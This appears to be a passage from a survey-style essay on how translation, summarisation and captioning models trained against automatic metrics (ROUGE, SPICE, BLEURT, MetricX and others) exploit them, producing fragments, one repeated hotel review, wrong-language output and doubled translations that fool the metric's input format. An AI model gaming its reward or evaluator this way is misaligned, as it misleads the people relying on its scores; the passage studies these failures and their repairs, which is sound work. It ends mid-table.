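*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural translation system that was about to replace Google's statistical one. The team first trained it by likelihood, to predict each next word in a human translation, and then refined it by reinforcement learning. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, the reward was a close relative called GLEU. It counts matching n-grams as a share of the output's n-grams and as a share of the reference's, and takes the smaller of the two. The team kept a small likelihood term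 in the objective to stabilise training.

On English–French, the refinement raised a single model's BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92. On English–German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set. The team then asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 English–French translations from 0 to 6. The neural systems in this comparison each combined eight models.

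| English–French translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best statistical system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

The human rating rose by about 0.18 for each point of BLEU between the statistical system and the first neural one. At that rate, the extra 0.81 points from reinforcement learning should have added 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. A difference that small on 500 sentences is no evidence of harm. Wu and colleagues suggest the sample may have been too small, raters may not notice a gain of this size, or BLEU may not match what people value. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted it improved anything except BLEU.

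Much of the BLEU gain from reinforcement learning could also be achieved by changing the search procedure. The team had separately added two simple search rules, one to stop it favouring short outputs and one to stop it skipping parts of the source. On the development set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 without these rules, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 when each model had its best settings. The team's explanation is that the reward had already taught the model to translate the whole sentence, a benefit the two rules could mostly provide without it.

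### Summaries that scored well and read badly

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used news articles to test what happens without the likelihood term that Google kept in its mixed objective. They trained one version of their model on likelihood alone, one on a ROUGE reward alone after initial likelihood training, and one on a mixture. The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed.

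At each step of reinforcement learning, the model generated one summary by random sampling, and the update made that summary more likely only if it scored higher on ROUGE than the model's greedy summary. Afterwards, crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
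| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the best ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries. Relevance also fell, even though ROUGE is supposed to measure how well a summary covers the important content. The most common fault was a string of broken-off sentences towards the end. One summary, of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix, ended: "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood model's summary of the same article and 44.0 for the mixture's.

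The reference for that article contains the words "the", "race", "in" and "and", so they can raise the ROUGE score in any fragment. The summary also reported that the driver Jenson Button "has out-qualified" and finished ahead of a rival. Button never started the race, but those words still raised the score because the reference used them about Lewis Hamilton.

Training on different ROUGE variants produced different faults. When Paulus and colleagues trained a model on ROUGE-2, which counts shared bigrams, its summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

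### Captions that named the right things repeatedly

Image captioning researchers had already met a similar problem with SPICE, a metric that seemed much better than BLEU. SPICE converts a caption and its references into graphs of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then compares the graphs. Its scores had correlated strongly with human ratings, and it ranked human captions above those of the systems in a leading competition. Older overlap metrics ranked the winning systems above people, even though people's captions were still much better.

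Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained the same captioning model on several different rewards. Training on SPICE alone produced long, repetitive captions. For a photograph of a fire truck, the model described a double-decker bus and continued "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". SPICE scores a caption by the objects and relations it mentions, almost regardless of whether the sentence is well formed.

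The team then averaged SPICE with CIDEr, an overlap metric designed for captions, and called the mixture SPIDEr. A model trained on SPIDEr described the same photograph as "a red fire truck is on a city street". For comparison, the team trained another model on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE and METEOR (another word-overlap metric), which were the standard metrics of the time. Three raters judged each caption for 492 images. They did not rate the SPICE-only model's captions, which the team had already rejected as ungrammatical.

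The raters found 38% of the likelihood-trained model's captions at least acceptable. Both metric-trained models did significantly better. The SPIDEr model beat the one trained on the standard metrics by 4 percentage points, although its scores on those metrics were the same or lower (on CIDEr, for example, 1.000 against 1.013). The raters accepted 87% of human captions, far more than for any of the systems.

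This experiment is the clearest early case in which optimising automatic metrics produced text that human readers judged to be better. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of metric. Liu and colleagues argue that captions people consider good should score highly on a captioning metric, and that captions that score highly should be good. SPICE met the first condition but not the second, and its correlation with human ratings had not revealed this failure. Later researchers kept using the mixture, SPIDEr. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) found that CIDEr and SPIDEr gave the best overall results as rewards, although SPICE was slow to compute.

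### The common mechanism, and why likelihood helps

BLEU, ROUGE and SPICE each measure part of what makes a text good. None measures fluency directly, but a model that has learned to imitate human writing is fluent anyway. Among its outputs, those that share more words with the reference usually convey more of the reference's meaning, so the metric ranks them fairly well. Reinforcement learning makes these rankings unreliable. If adding a stray "in" or another "with a bus" raises the score, training makes the model more likely to add it, and nothing in the reward directly penalises the bad grammar. This is causal Goodhart, and it turns into extremal Goodhart as such texts become common.

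Mixing in the likelihood objective restores some of the missing defence. The mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues was

loss = γ × reward loss + (1 − γ) × likelihood loss

The likelihood loss is the sum of −log p over the words of the human summary, where p is the model's probability for each word given the article and the preceding words. If the model shifts probability towards fragments such as "In. And.", less remains for the words in the human summary, and the loss rises. The team set γ to 0.9984. Because γ also has to correct for the different sizes of the two losses, the likelihood loss may have more influence than its small weight suggests.

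The mixture kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 on the first set of articles. On a second set, from the *New York Times*, it kept nearly all of the gain, scoring 47.03, compared with 47.22 for the reward alone and 44.26 for likelihood alone. Human raters scored the mixture about 0.3 points above the likelihood model on both scales. With 100 articles and no reported margin of error, this is weak evidence that the mixture improved on likelihood. The evidence that it prevented the collapse in readability is much stronger, because it scored nearly three points above the reward-only model on that scale.

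Other summarisation researchers adopted a mixed loss to keep summaries readable. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used one in all its reinforcement learning experiments and added rewards for covering the salient content and for making claims that follow from the source. In its human evaluation, its summaries beat those of an earlier likelihood-trained model on both relevance and readability.

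Including likelihood in the training objective preserves fluency much better than accuracy. For the Grand Prix article, the mixed model wrote that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but false. Likelihood also doesn't supply information that the metric lacks. Wu and colleagues included a likelihood term, but their BLEU gain still brought no gain in human ratings. Mixing is therefore best seen as a way to limit damage, and a developer still needs a good reward to improve the text.

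### Was the reward doing the work?

These explanations assume that the model learns from the reward, which some researchers came to doubt. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, called reinforcement learning unstable and hard to use with large translation systems, but with careful tuning they achieved the best published result on a Chinese–English test set.

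In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English system with a BLEU reward, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, and the score rose to 30.72.

Their explanation is that training made the model's probabilities more concentrated, or "peakier". A model learns only from the words it samples, and it mostly samples words that already have a high probability. If every reward is positive, each update tends to make those words even more likely, regardless of their quality. This concentration can by itself raise BLEU a little.

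The reward could be slow to change the model's preferences. In simulations that gave the highest reward to one correct word in a vocabulary of about 30,000, training could move that word to first place if the model initially ranked it second. If it started third or fourth, 100,000 updates were not enough. In the real system, when the reference word was not the model's first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly corrected errors where the right word already ranked close to first, and the small BLEU gains of the period were weak evidence about the reward.

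Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test under more varied conditions and reached a different conclusion. When they trained a system further on the kind of text it had already been trained on, even the best BLEU reward added only about half a point, so a meaningful reward could not beat a constant one by much. They then adapted a system trained on one collection of texts to a different collection.

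| Adaptation to a new kind of text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, one sampled translation per sentence, best setting | 24.86 |
| BLEU reward, five sampled translations per sentence | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on human translations | 29.38 |

A constant reward made the model's output distribution much more peaked without improving its score, though at a lower learning rate it added 0.09 points. The BLEU reward worked best when the team allowed negative values, which let updates push the model away from poor translations as well as towards good ones. These results are good evidence that the reward matters when a model has something to learn, but because BLEU was both the reward and the test, they are not evidence that readers would judge the translations to be better.

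The summarisation and captioning experiments also suggest that sharper probabilities are not the whole explanation, because the faults depended closely on the metric. Training on ROUGE-L led to broken fragments, on ROUGE-2 to summaries of maximum length, and on SPICE to repeated objects. Choshen and colleagues' doubts apply best to small gains in a system that has already learned most of what it can from its data, such as the gain of less than one point in Google's experiment.

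### The move away from word overlap

By the end of the 2010s, researchers were replacing the metrics instead of just limiting their influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, from 2019, warned that a pure ROUGE reward can cause repetition and less fluent text. It instead used BERTScore, which compares words using learned representations of their meaning in context. According to Gehrmann, rewards of this kind significantly reduced the problem, because a model could no longer score well by producing relevant words without a fluent context.

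In a parallel line of work, a 2020 summarisation project trained its reward model directly on human preferences instead of using an existing metric. This approach spread to general-purpose chatbots. Gehrmann writes that, as of 2025, developers of large language models mostly take their training signal from models that assess quality or from answers that a program can verify.

BLEU is now used mainly to report results. Most translation papers still include it, but few developers of leading systems train on it any more.

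## Do learned translation metrics hold up better as targets?

A learned metric can give a high score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference, which makes it a more promising target than BLEU. In a 2021 experiment, professional translators preferred the outputs that a learned metric had selected from a strong system's candidates. But when researchers applied such metrics to poor candidates, or trained systems directly on the metrics, scores often rose while the translations got worse. The faults differed from those of word overlap and included wrong dates, text in the wrong language, and a hotel review that one system gave as the translation of hundreds of unrelated sentences.

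### A human preference that BLEU missed

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested MBR decoding at Google on translation between English and German. For each test sentence, they drew 1,000 random candidates and measured how similar these were to each other using BLEU, chrF, two versions of BLEURT, and YiSi, which compares learned representations of words but is not trained on human ratings. Their baseline was beam search, then the standard method, which extends a few promising partial translations in parallel and returns roughly the most probable result. Professional translators then marked errors using MQM.

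| English–German output | BLEU | BLEURT (newer version) | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

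Both versions of BLEURT cut the penalty by about a fifth compared with beam search, a statistically significant gain. With the newer version, major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. BLEU fell by almost nine points on the same outputs, so a team that watched only BLEU would have rejected the improvement. The penalty for German-to-English translation also fell, from 0.345 to 0.272, but there was less room for improvement and the paper does not mark the difference as significant.

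BLEURT still overrated the MBR output selected using it, scoring that output above the human translation, which had less than a quarter of the penalty. Ordinary noise in a metric would produce this result. In 2024, Kovacs and colleagues used human evaluation to test MBR with newer metrics.

### Where the same method failed

The gain depended on the quality of the candidates. Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller translation model (93 million parameters instead of 375 million) and had professionals rate the outputs from 0 to 6. MBR with BLEURT had raised the rating from 4.47 to 4.67 with the large model, but it lowered the rating from 4.31 to 3.55 with the small one, even though the BLEURT score still rose slightly. MBR uses the candidates both as options and as stand-ins for the reference, so a weak model hurts in both roles. When the team mixed the two models' candidates,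 taking the options from the weak model lowered the BLEURT score more than taking the stand-ins from it.

They also tried best-of-n selection from the large model's 1,000 candidates with two QE versions of COMET, which had been the best QE metrics in WMT's two most recent comparisons.

| English–German output, large model | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
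| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Best of 1,000 by COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Best of 1,000 by COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Each QE metric gave by far the highest scores to the translations it selected, but raters judged both sets worse than plain beam search output. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source, and MBR tends to discard such outliers.

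Deutsch, Dror and Roth show in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that using a reference-free metric amounts to using one text-generating model to evaluate another. In principle, one could search for the output that the metric scores highest for a given source, which would be the metric's own translation. A system optimised for the metric moves towards this translation, including its mistakes. They conclude that researchers should not use such metrics to measure progress. However, Kim and colleagues point out that faulty references cannot distort QE scores, because QE uses no references.

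### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR to look for a metric's faults. They drew 100 candidates per sentence from German–English and English–German systems, used COMET to select one, and read the results. In one German source, a musician called Green left a band in 1970, three years after its founding, but the selected translation gave the year as 1980. Another selected translation misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene". In many such cases, most of the candidates had the right number or name, so MBR's usual protection against outliers had failed.

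Amrhein and Sennrich confirmed the pattern with a manual count. They found genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers when BLEU selected the translations, 4.6% with a variant of chrF, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version that learned to predict MQM scores.

To find out why, they measured how much COMET reacts to one small change:

1. Take the human reference and compute its average COMET score against the 100 candidates.
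2. Change one detail, such as a digit.
3. Score the altered text against the same 100 candidates and record the fall.
4. Make the same kind of change to an ordinary noun, for comparison.

| Change to the reference | Fall in score, German–English | Fall in score, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced in a number | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Whole number replaced | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| One letter replaced in a name | 0.056 | 0.064 |
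| Whole name replaced | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| One letter replaced in a noun | 0.270 | 0.180 |
| Whole noun replaced | 0.320 | 0.347 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1.277 | 1.560 |

A misspelled noun lowered the COMET score 11 to 16 times as much as a wrong digit, although readers can usually work out the intended word from a misspelling but can't work out the correct date from a wrong one. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, which is more than the effect of a wrong digit. A translation with the wrong year can therefore outscore a correct one if its phrasing is slightly better.

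The fault persisted when Amrhein and Sennrich compared candidates with two human references instead of with one another, so it was not just a side effect of comparing candidates. With the references, a changed number lowered the score by 0.068 on average, up from 0.037, while a changed noun lowered it by 0.360, up from 0.232. COMET had done better in an earlier WMT test, where it mostly ranked a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. The two results are compatible because even a small penalty decides between translations that are otherwise equally good, but candidates in a real pool differ in many ways at once, and those other differences can outweigh it.

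The obvious repair is to train the metric on more errors of this kind. Amrhein and Sennrich put wrong digits, numbers and letters into about 61,000 translations, lowered their human scores by a fixed penalty, and retrained COMET on these together with the original 640,000 examples. With the largest penalty, the retrained metric was more sensitive to several kinds of error in numbers and names than to errors in nouns, but replaced digits remained a weak point. When MBR used the retrained metric, the F1 score for agreement between numbers in the source and the translation (100 if all agree) rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English–German. Beam search reached nearly 96 in both directions. Adding more synthetic data did not help. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model COMET is built on represents different numbers in much the same way, and that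 later training can hardly undo this.

On average, the retrained versions' correlation with human ratings was within 0.006 of the original's. A standard validation would not have distinguished them, although they differed in how often they missed a wrong number. The study covered one metric and one language pair. According to the study, beam search makes such errors less often, so missing them does less harm when COMET only scores a system's ordinary output.

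### One hotel review for hundreds of sources

MBR can select only from what a system already produces. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removed that limit by training systems on the metrics. The study used minimum risk training, which, like reinforcement learning, makes high-scoring outputs more probable. It used 12 candidates per sentence and did this for six metrics in six language directions. The table gives the change in each score when the target metric peaked.

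| Target metric, English–German | Change in the target | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE (a learned metric related to COMET) | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore (the probability a language model gives the text) | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative. The system that Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German text, which begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly, "location of the hotel was basically excellent") and then praises the staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT compares an output with a reference, yet it gave this text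 a high score against references on unrelated subjects. For many sentences, the system trained on BARTScore produced the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the system's training data, which included many hotel reviews with almost the same content, making the text easy to produce. They suggest that BLEURT does not penalise it because BLEURT's own training data came from similar collections, but they did not test this. In the opposite direction, German to English, training on BLEURT caused no collapse, and COMET rose by 2.6%.

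The English–German system also improved before it collapsed. Early in training, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT, while BLEU and BERTScore fell. BLEURT then kept rising until it peaked after 5,750 updates, compared with 100 for German–English. A developer would have had to monitor something other than BLEURT to stop training before the collapse.

Two remedies prevented the collapse. One was to mix the metric with likelihood, as earlier summarisation researchers had done, with likelihood making up 40% to 60% of the training objective. The other was to train on two metrics at once, either BLEURT with BERTScore or BLEURT with COMET. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised both COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. To check for repeated sentences, the team computed the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when no two are alike. It was 6.58 bits for the BLEURT-only system, equivalent to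 about 96 different sentences in equal numbers. With either pair of metrics it was 11.55 bits, which matches the human references and is the maximum for 3,003 sentences. However, no human rated the repaired systems, and Yan and colleagues caution that their method cannot detect a defect that all the metrics share.

COMET did much better than BLEURT in this test. The outputs optimised for COMET lost 15% in BLEU, but that alone does not show harm, because human raters in the Google experiment preferred outputs that had lost a quarter of their BLEU score. It is unknown whether those raters would also have preferred the COMET outputs.

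### The wrong language, and no translation at all

By 2024 newer metrics had overtaken these. Kim and colleagues describe xCOMET and MetricX as the two strongest reference-based metrics in that year's WMT comparison. Both can also run without a reference, which makes them attractive as rewards for languages with few human translations. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, tried this with language models that translate among about 100 languages, training only on untranslated text.

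They found that both metrics gave good scores to outputs that were not acceptable translations. In the examples below, the system had to translate an English sentence about the safety of gymnasts into Chinese. XCOMET scores go up to 100 and MetricX scores range from −25 to 0. Higher is better on both.

| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent translation into Korean | 97.90 | −2.36 |
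| An English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about training and competition | 81.06 | −2.05 |
| A flawed Chinese translation, written out twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |

MetricX scores are modelled on the MQM scale, where a score between −2 and −3 corresponds to two or three minor errors. For a French sentence that should have been translated into German, MetricX gave −0.37 to a French paraphrase and −0.35 to an Italian translation, both close to perfect. The paper prints the paraphrase's xCOMET score as −99.19, which looks like a misprint.

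Most of these outputs keep the meaning of the source, and the metrics seem to compare meaning without checking which language the output is in. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* tested for language mismatch in 2024, so researchers already knew of this weakness in the COMET family. The doubled translation exploits the input format of MetricX and xCOMET, which join the source, the output and any reference into a single text. When a system writes its translation twice, the second copy sits where the reference would be, and the metric scores the output as matching it. In a preliminary run, a model with half a billion parameters learned to do this every time, but the larger models never did.

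The main experiment used a form of reinforcement learning that compares each translation's score with the average for eight translations of the same sentence. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. Average length fell from 83 tokens to 40, compared with 62 for the references. Some of that fall may be due to the switch of language, since the same content takes fewer tokens in some languages.

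### A repaired reward

Liu and colleagues then built a reward that closes the gaps they had found. They call the whole method WALAR. For a source x and an output y:

reward = −25 if y is in the wrong language

reward = QE(x, y) + 20 × F1(x, y′) otherwise

QE is the MetricX score. One program first masks any words that belong to another language, which leaves y′. Without this masking, a system could raise its F1 score by copying words from the source. A language-identification program then makes the first decision. Many other systems could use this type of check.

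F1 measures whether the output covers the source and nothing else. A multilingual model compares every source word with every output word, and the method links two words if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. Precision P is the number of links divided by the length of the output, recall R is the number of links divided by the length of the source, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a source has ten words and a faithful translation also has ten, all linked one to one. F1 is 1 and adds 20 points. If the system appends six invented words, precision falls to 10/16, F1 to 0.77 and the bonus to 15.4. If it leaves out three words instead, recall falls to 7/10, F1 to 0.82 and the bonus to 16.5. Either error lowers the bonus by several points, which is more than the small differences in MetricX scores between fluent outputs.

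Liu and colleagues trained versions of LLaMAX3-8B with different parts of the reward. In the table, spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text the same way across languages. xCOMET here uses references and gives the minimum score to any output in the wrong language. Both columns show averages for translation into seven languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
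|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| QE only | 92.4% | 40 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| QE and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| QE, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 20.87 | 72.43 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check alone stopped the collapse, but spBLEU stayed well below its starting value while xCOMET rose above its own. Liu and colleagues attribute this to added content. Length cannot fully explain it, since the original model's outputs were even longer. Adding word alignment brought output length close to that of the references and gave the best spBLEU. Liu and colleagues describe the full reward as best on both metrics, but in their reported results the version without word alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET.

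The team faced a similar trade-off in setting the weight for word alignment. As the weight increased from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.88 to 19.71 on the validation data, while MetricX and xCOMET both got slightly worse. At 25, all three were worse than at 20. The team chose 20 based on spBLEU, a word-overlap metric, partly because training had directly optimised a neural metric and might have inflated scores from neural metrics. Word overlap is an imperfect check on a learned metric, since BLEU had fallen in the Google experiment while quality rose.

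The full method improved all three models tested. For LLaMAX3-8B, average spBLEU over 1,414 language directions rose from 17.27 to 19.49, and the average score from an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Training on the best of 32 candidates, as chosen by the same reward, raised spBLEU less, to 18.82. The improved LLaMAX3-8B still scored below NLLB-200, an older and much smaller model built only for translation, which reached 24.32 spBLEU.

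Native speakers compared the trained model with the original in two directions, without knowing which was which.

| Direction | Trained model better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a repaired learned metric can serve as a reward and produce translations that people prefer. It is weaker evidence for the individual repairs. The speakers did not see outputs from the version without word alignment, so we don't know whether that version was worse to read or only worded differently from the references. The repairs also cover only the faults that Liu and colleagues noticed. For instance, the new reward would miss a changed digit if the aligner linked 1970 to 1980.

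### Omissions, additions and other blind spots

Other researchers have looked for such faults without training a system. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports that QE metrics are systematically biased against longer texts. It tested MetricX, a QE version of COMET and two AI judges on expert-corrected translations into ten languages, so that real errors could not explain a fall in the score. A reward with this bias would encourage a system to leave things out. The bias is compatible with the good scores that MetricX gave to invented clauses, because it is an average tendency across many correct texts, whereas the invented clauses came from systems that training had pushed towards whatever MetricX overrated.

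*XQ-MEval* (2026) took a more controlled approach by planting errors in good translations. The instructions for an omission were to delete a word or phrase that carries important information, and for an addition, to insert information that the original does not contain. Tests of nine metrics on this data showed that translations of equal quality can receive different scores in different languages. If a multilingual reward has no language check, this bias could itself raise the score for answering in the wrong language.

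Omissions are also awkward because many newer metrics mark the faulty words in a translation, and an omission leaves no words to mark. WMT therefore had entrants in its 2026 evaluation task report omissions in a separate field, as minor or major. The conference programme, reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists two further papers on the problem. *QEbreak*, by Maksim Silchenko, is a preregistered audit of whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently. *Obligatory Slots*, by Luxshan Thavarasa and colleagues, concerns information that the target language requires but the source leaves unstated. According to its title, a system evaluated without references can drop such information without penalty.

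Some translation faults show up only when a sentence is read in context. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, manually compared metric scores with human judgements and found that they agreed in most cases. But the metrics tended to overrate literal translations, and they had trouble with register (how formal a text is) and with sentences whose meaning depends on the rest of the paragraph. One literal translation scored well although it made little sense in a passage about a purse. Metrics can process longer passages, but Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, point out that it is unclear whether the resulting scores reflect document quality. Their framework generates pairs of documents to test this.

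Translation metrics keep changing. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) prompted open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations, mark the errors and correct them. The models' rankings of whole systems agreed with human judgements better than those of traditional neural metrics. This result shows how well the models evaluate existing translations. COMET-QE in 2021 and MetricX in 2024 were supported by the same kind of evidence before anyone optimised a system for them.

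## Is it enough to evaluate with a different metric?

A common precaution is to optimise a system for one metric and report its score on another. This exposes faults that only the first metric has, but not faults that both share, and learned translation metrics share many. With a very different metric, such as BLEU, the score can instead fall when translations get better. Kovacs and colleagues point out that some earlier work assumed a second metric was enough, and give *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) as an example.

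### Two selections that the metrics could not tell apart

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) had already compared such scores with human ratings. Its team selected translations from up to 200 candidates, using either the COMET-QE score alone or a weighted sum of several reference-free scores, with the weights tuned to give the best COMET score. Higher is better for the MQM scores below, unlike the usual MQM penalties.

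| English–Russian output | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | Human rating (1 to 5) | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 23.86 | 0.695 | 0.536 | 3.62 | 79.78 |
| Best candidate by COMET-QE | 20.32 | 0.713 | 0.621 | 3.25 | 76.25 |
| Best candidate by tuned sum | 22.42 | 0.724 | 0.644 | 3.65 | 85.97 |

Selection by COMET-QE made the translations worse, while the tuned sum significantly improved the MQM score. In both cases COMET and BLEURT rose and BLEU fell, so none of the three distinguished the harmful method from the helpful one. BLEU fell more with COMET-QE selection, but this was at most a hint of the harm. On all four of the study's test sets, selection by COMET-QE raised COMET and BLEURT but lowered the average human rating, though in one case by only 0.01.

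### What metric interference means

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave this problem a name and a formal definition. Metric interference occurs when developers use the same or a related metric both to build a system and to evaluate it. In an ordinary evaluation, a metric M estimates the quality q̂ of a system's output h(x) from the source x, the output and a reference r:

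q̂ = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the output itself depends on a metric M′:

q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The metric used to develop the system or select its outputs, M′, may be the evaluation metric M itself, or a metric whose scores correlate with those of M for reasons other than quality. Interference is direct when M′ is used to choose among finished outputs, as in best-of-n selection and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. It is indirect when M′ is used to filter the training data or as a training signal, which changes the system's weights θ, so that the output becomes h(x; θ(M′)). Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more than indirect interference.

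The ordinary-noise model shows how much a related metric can hide. Suppose that both metrics measure quality plus a shared error plus an error of their own:

optimised metric = quality + shared error + own error

second metric = quality + shared error + a different own error

Suppose two metrics each measure quality plus an error they share and an error of their own. Quality has variance 1, each error has variance ½, and all are independent and normally distributed. Choosing the best of 100 candidates by the first metric then yields an average gain of 3.55 points on that metric, 2.66 on the second and 1.77 in quality. Evaluating with the second metric therefore removes only half of the overestimate. If the second metric did not share an error with the first, its gain would be 1.77, equal to the gain in quality.

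The two metrics in this example have a correlation of 0.75. But two metrics with no shared error would have the same correlation if quality had variance 1.5 instead of 1. A developer therefore can't tell from their correlation whether two metrics agree because both measure quality or because they share errors.

### Filtering did little damage

Pombal and colleagues tested indirect interference by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B, a small general-purpose language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by highest score on one of three QE metrics: CometKiwi, which belongs to the COMET family, and the reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX. In the results below, xCOMET and MetricX are the reference-based versions, and lower scores are better only for MetricX.

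| Training data, English–Chinese | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.36 | 21.70 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| Chosen by CometKiwi | 26.57 | 26.16 | 79.28 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 26.13 | 24.16 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 24.04 | 23.07 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

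Filtering gave a better score than random data in 25 of the study's 27 comparisons for this language pair, counting the reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX. No human rated these systems, but a fault shared by the metrics is less likely to explain gains on both word-overlap and learned metrics than gains on learned metrics alone.

Each filter also gave the best result on its own metric, which makes it hard to say which filter is best. The filters chose very different data. CometKiwi and MetricX had about 4,800 of their 80,000 pairs in common, and xCOMET and MetricX had only a few dozen.

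This bias was much weaker for English–German, German–English and Chinese–English, where the data selected with CometKiwi scored best in 26 of 27 comparisons, including all those on xCOMET. The evidence that filtering favours the filter's own metric therefore comes mainly from English–Chinese.

One filter did cause visible harm. For English–German, selecting data with xCOMET lowered chrF from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46, but raised the reference-based xCOMET score from 62.34 to 64.91. A developer who both filtered and evaluated with xCOMET would therefore have reported an improvement. Evaluating with COMET would have exposed the problem, but evaluating with BLEURT would not, because BLEURT also rose slightly.

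### Selecting outputs split the metrics

To study direct interference, Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation. They drew 20 candidate translations for each sentence and applied MBR with four different metrics.

| English–Chinese output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
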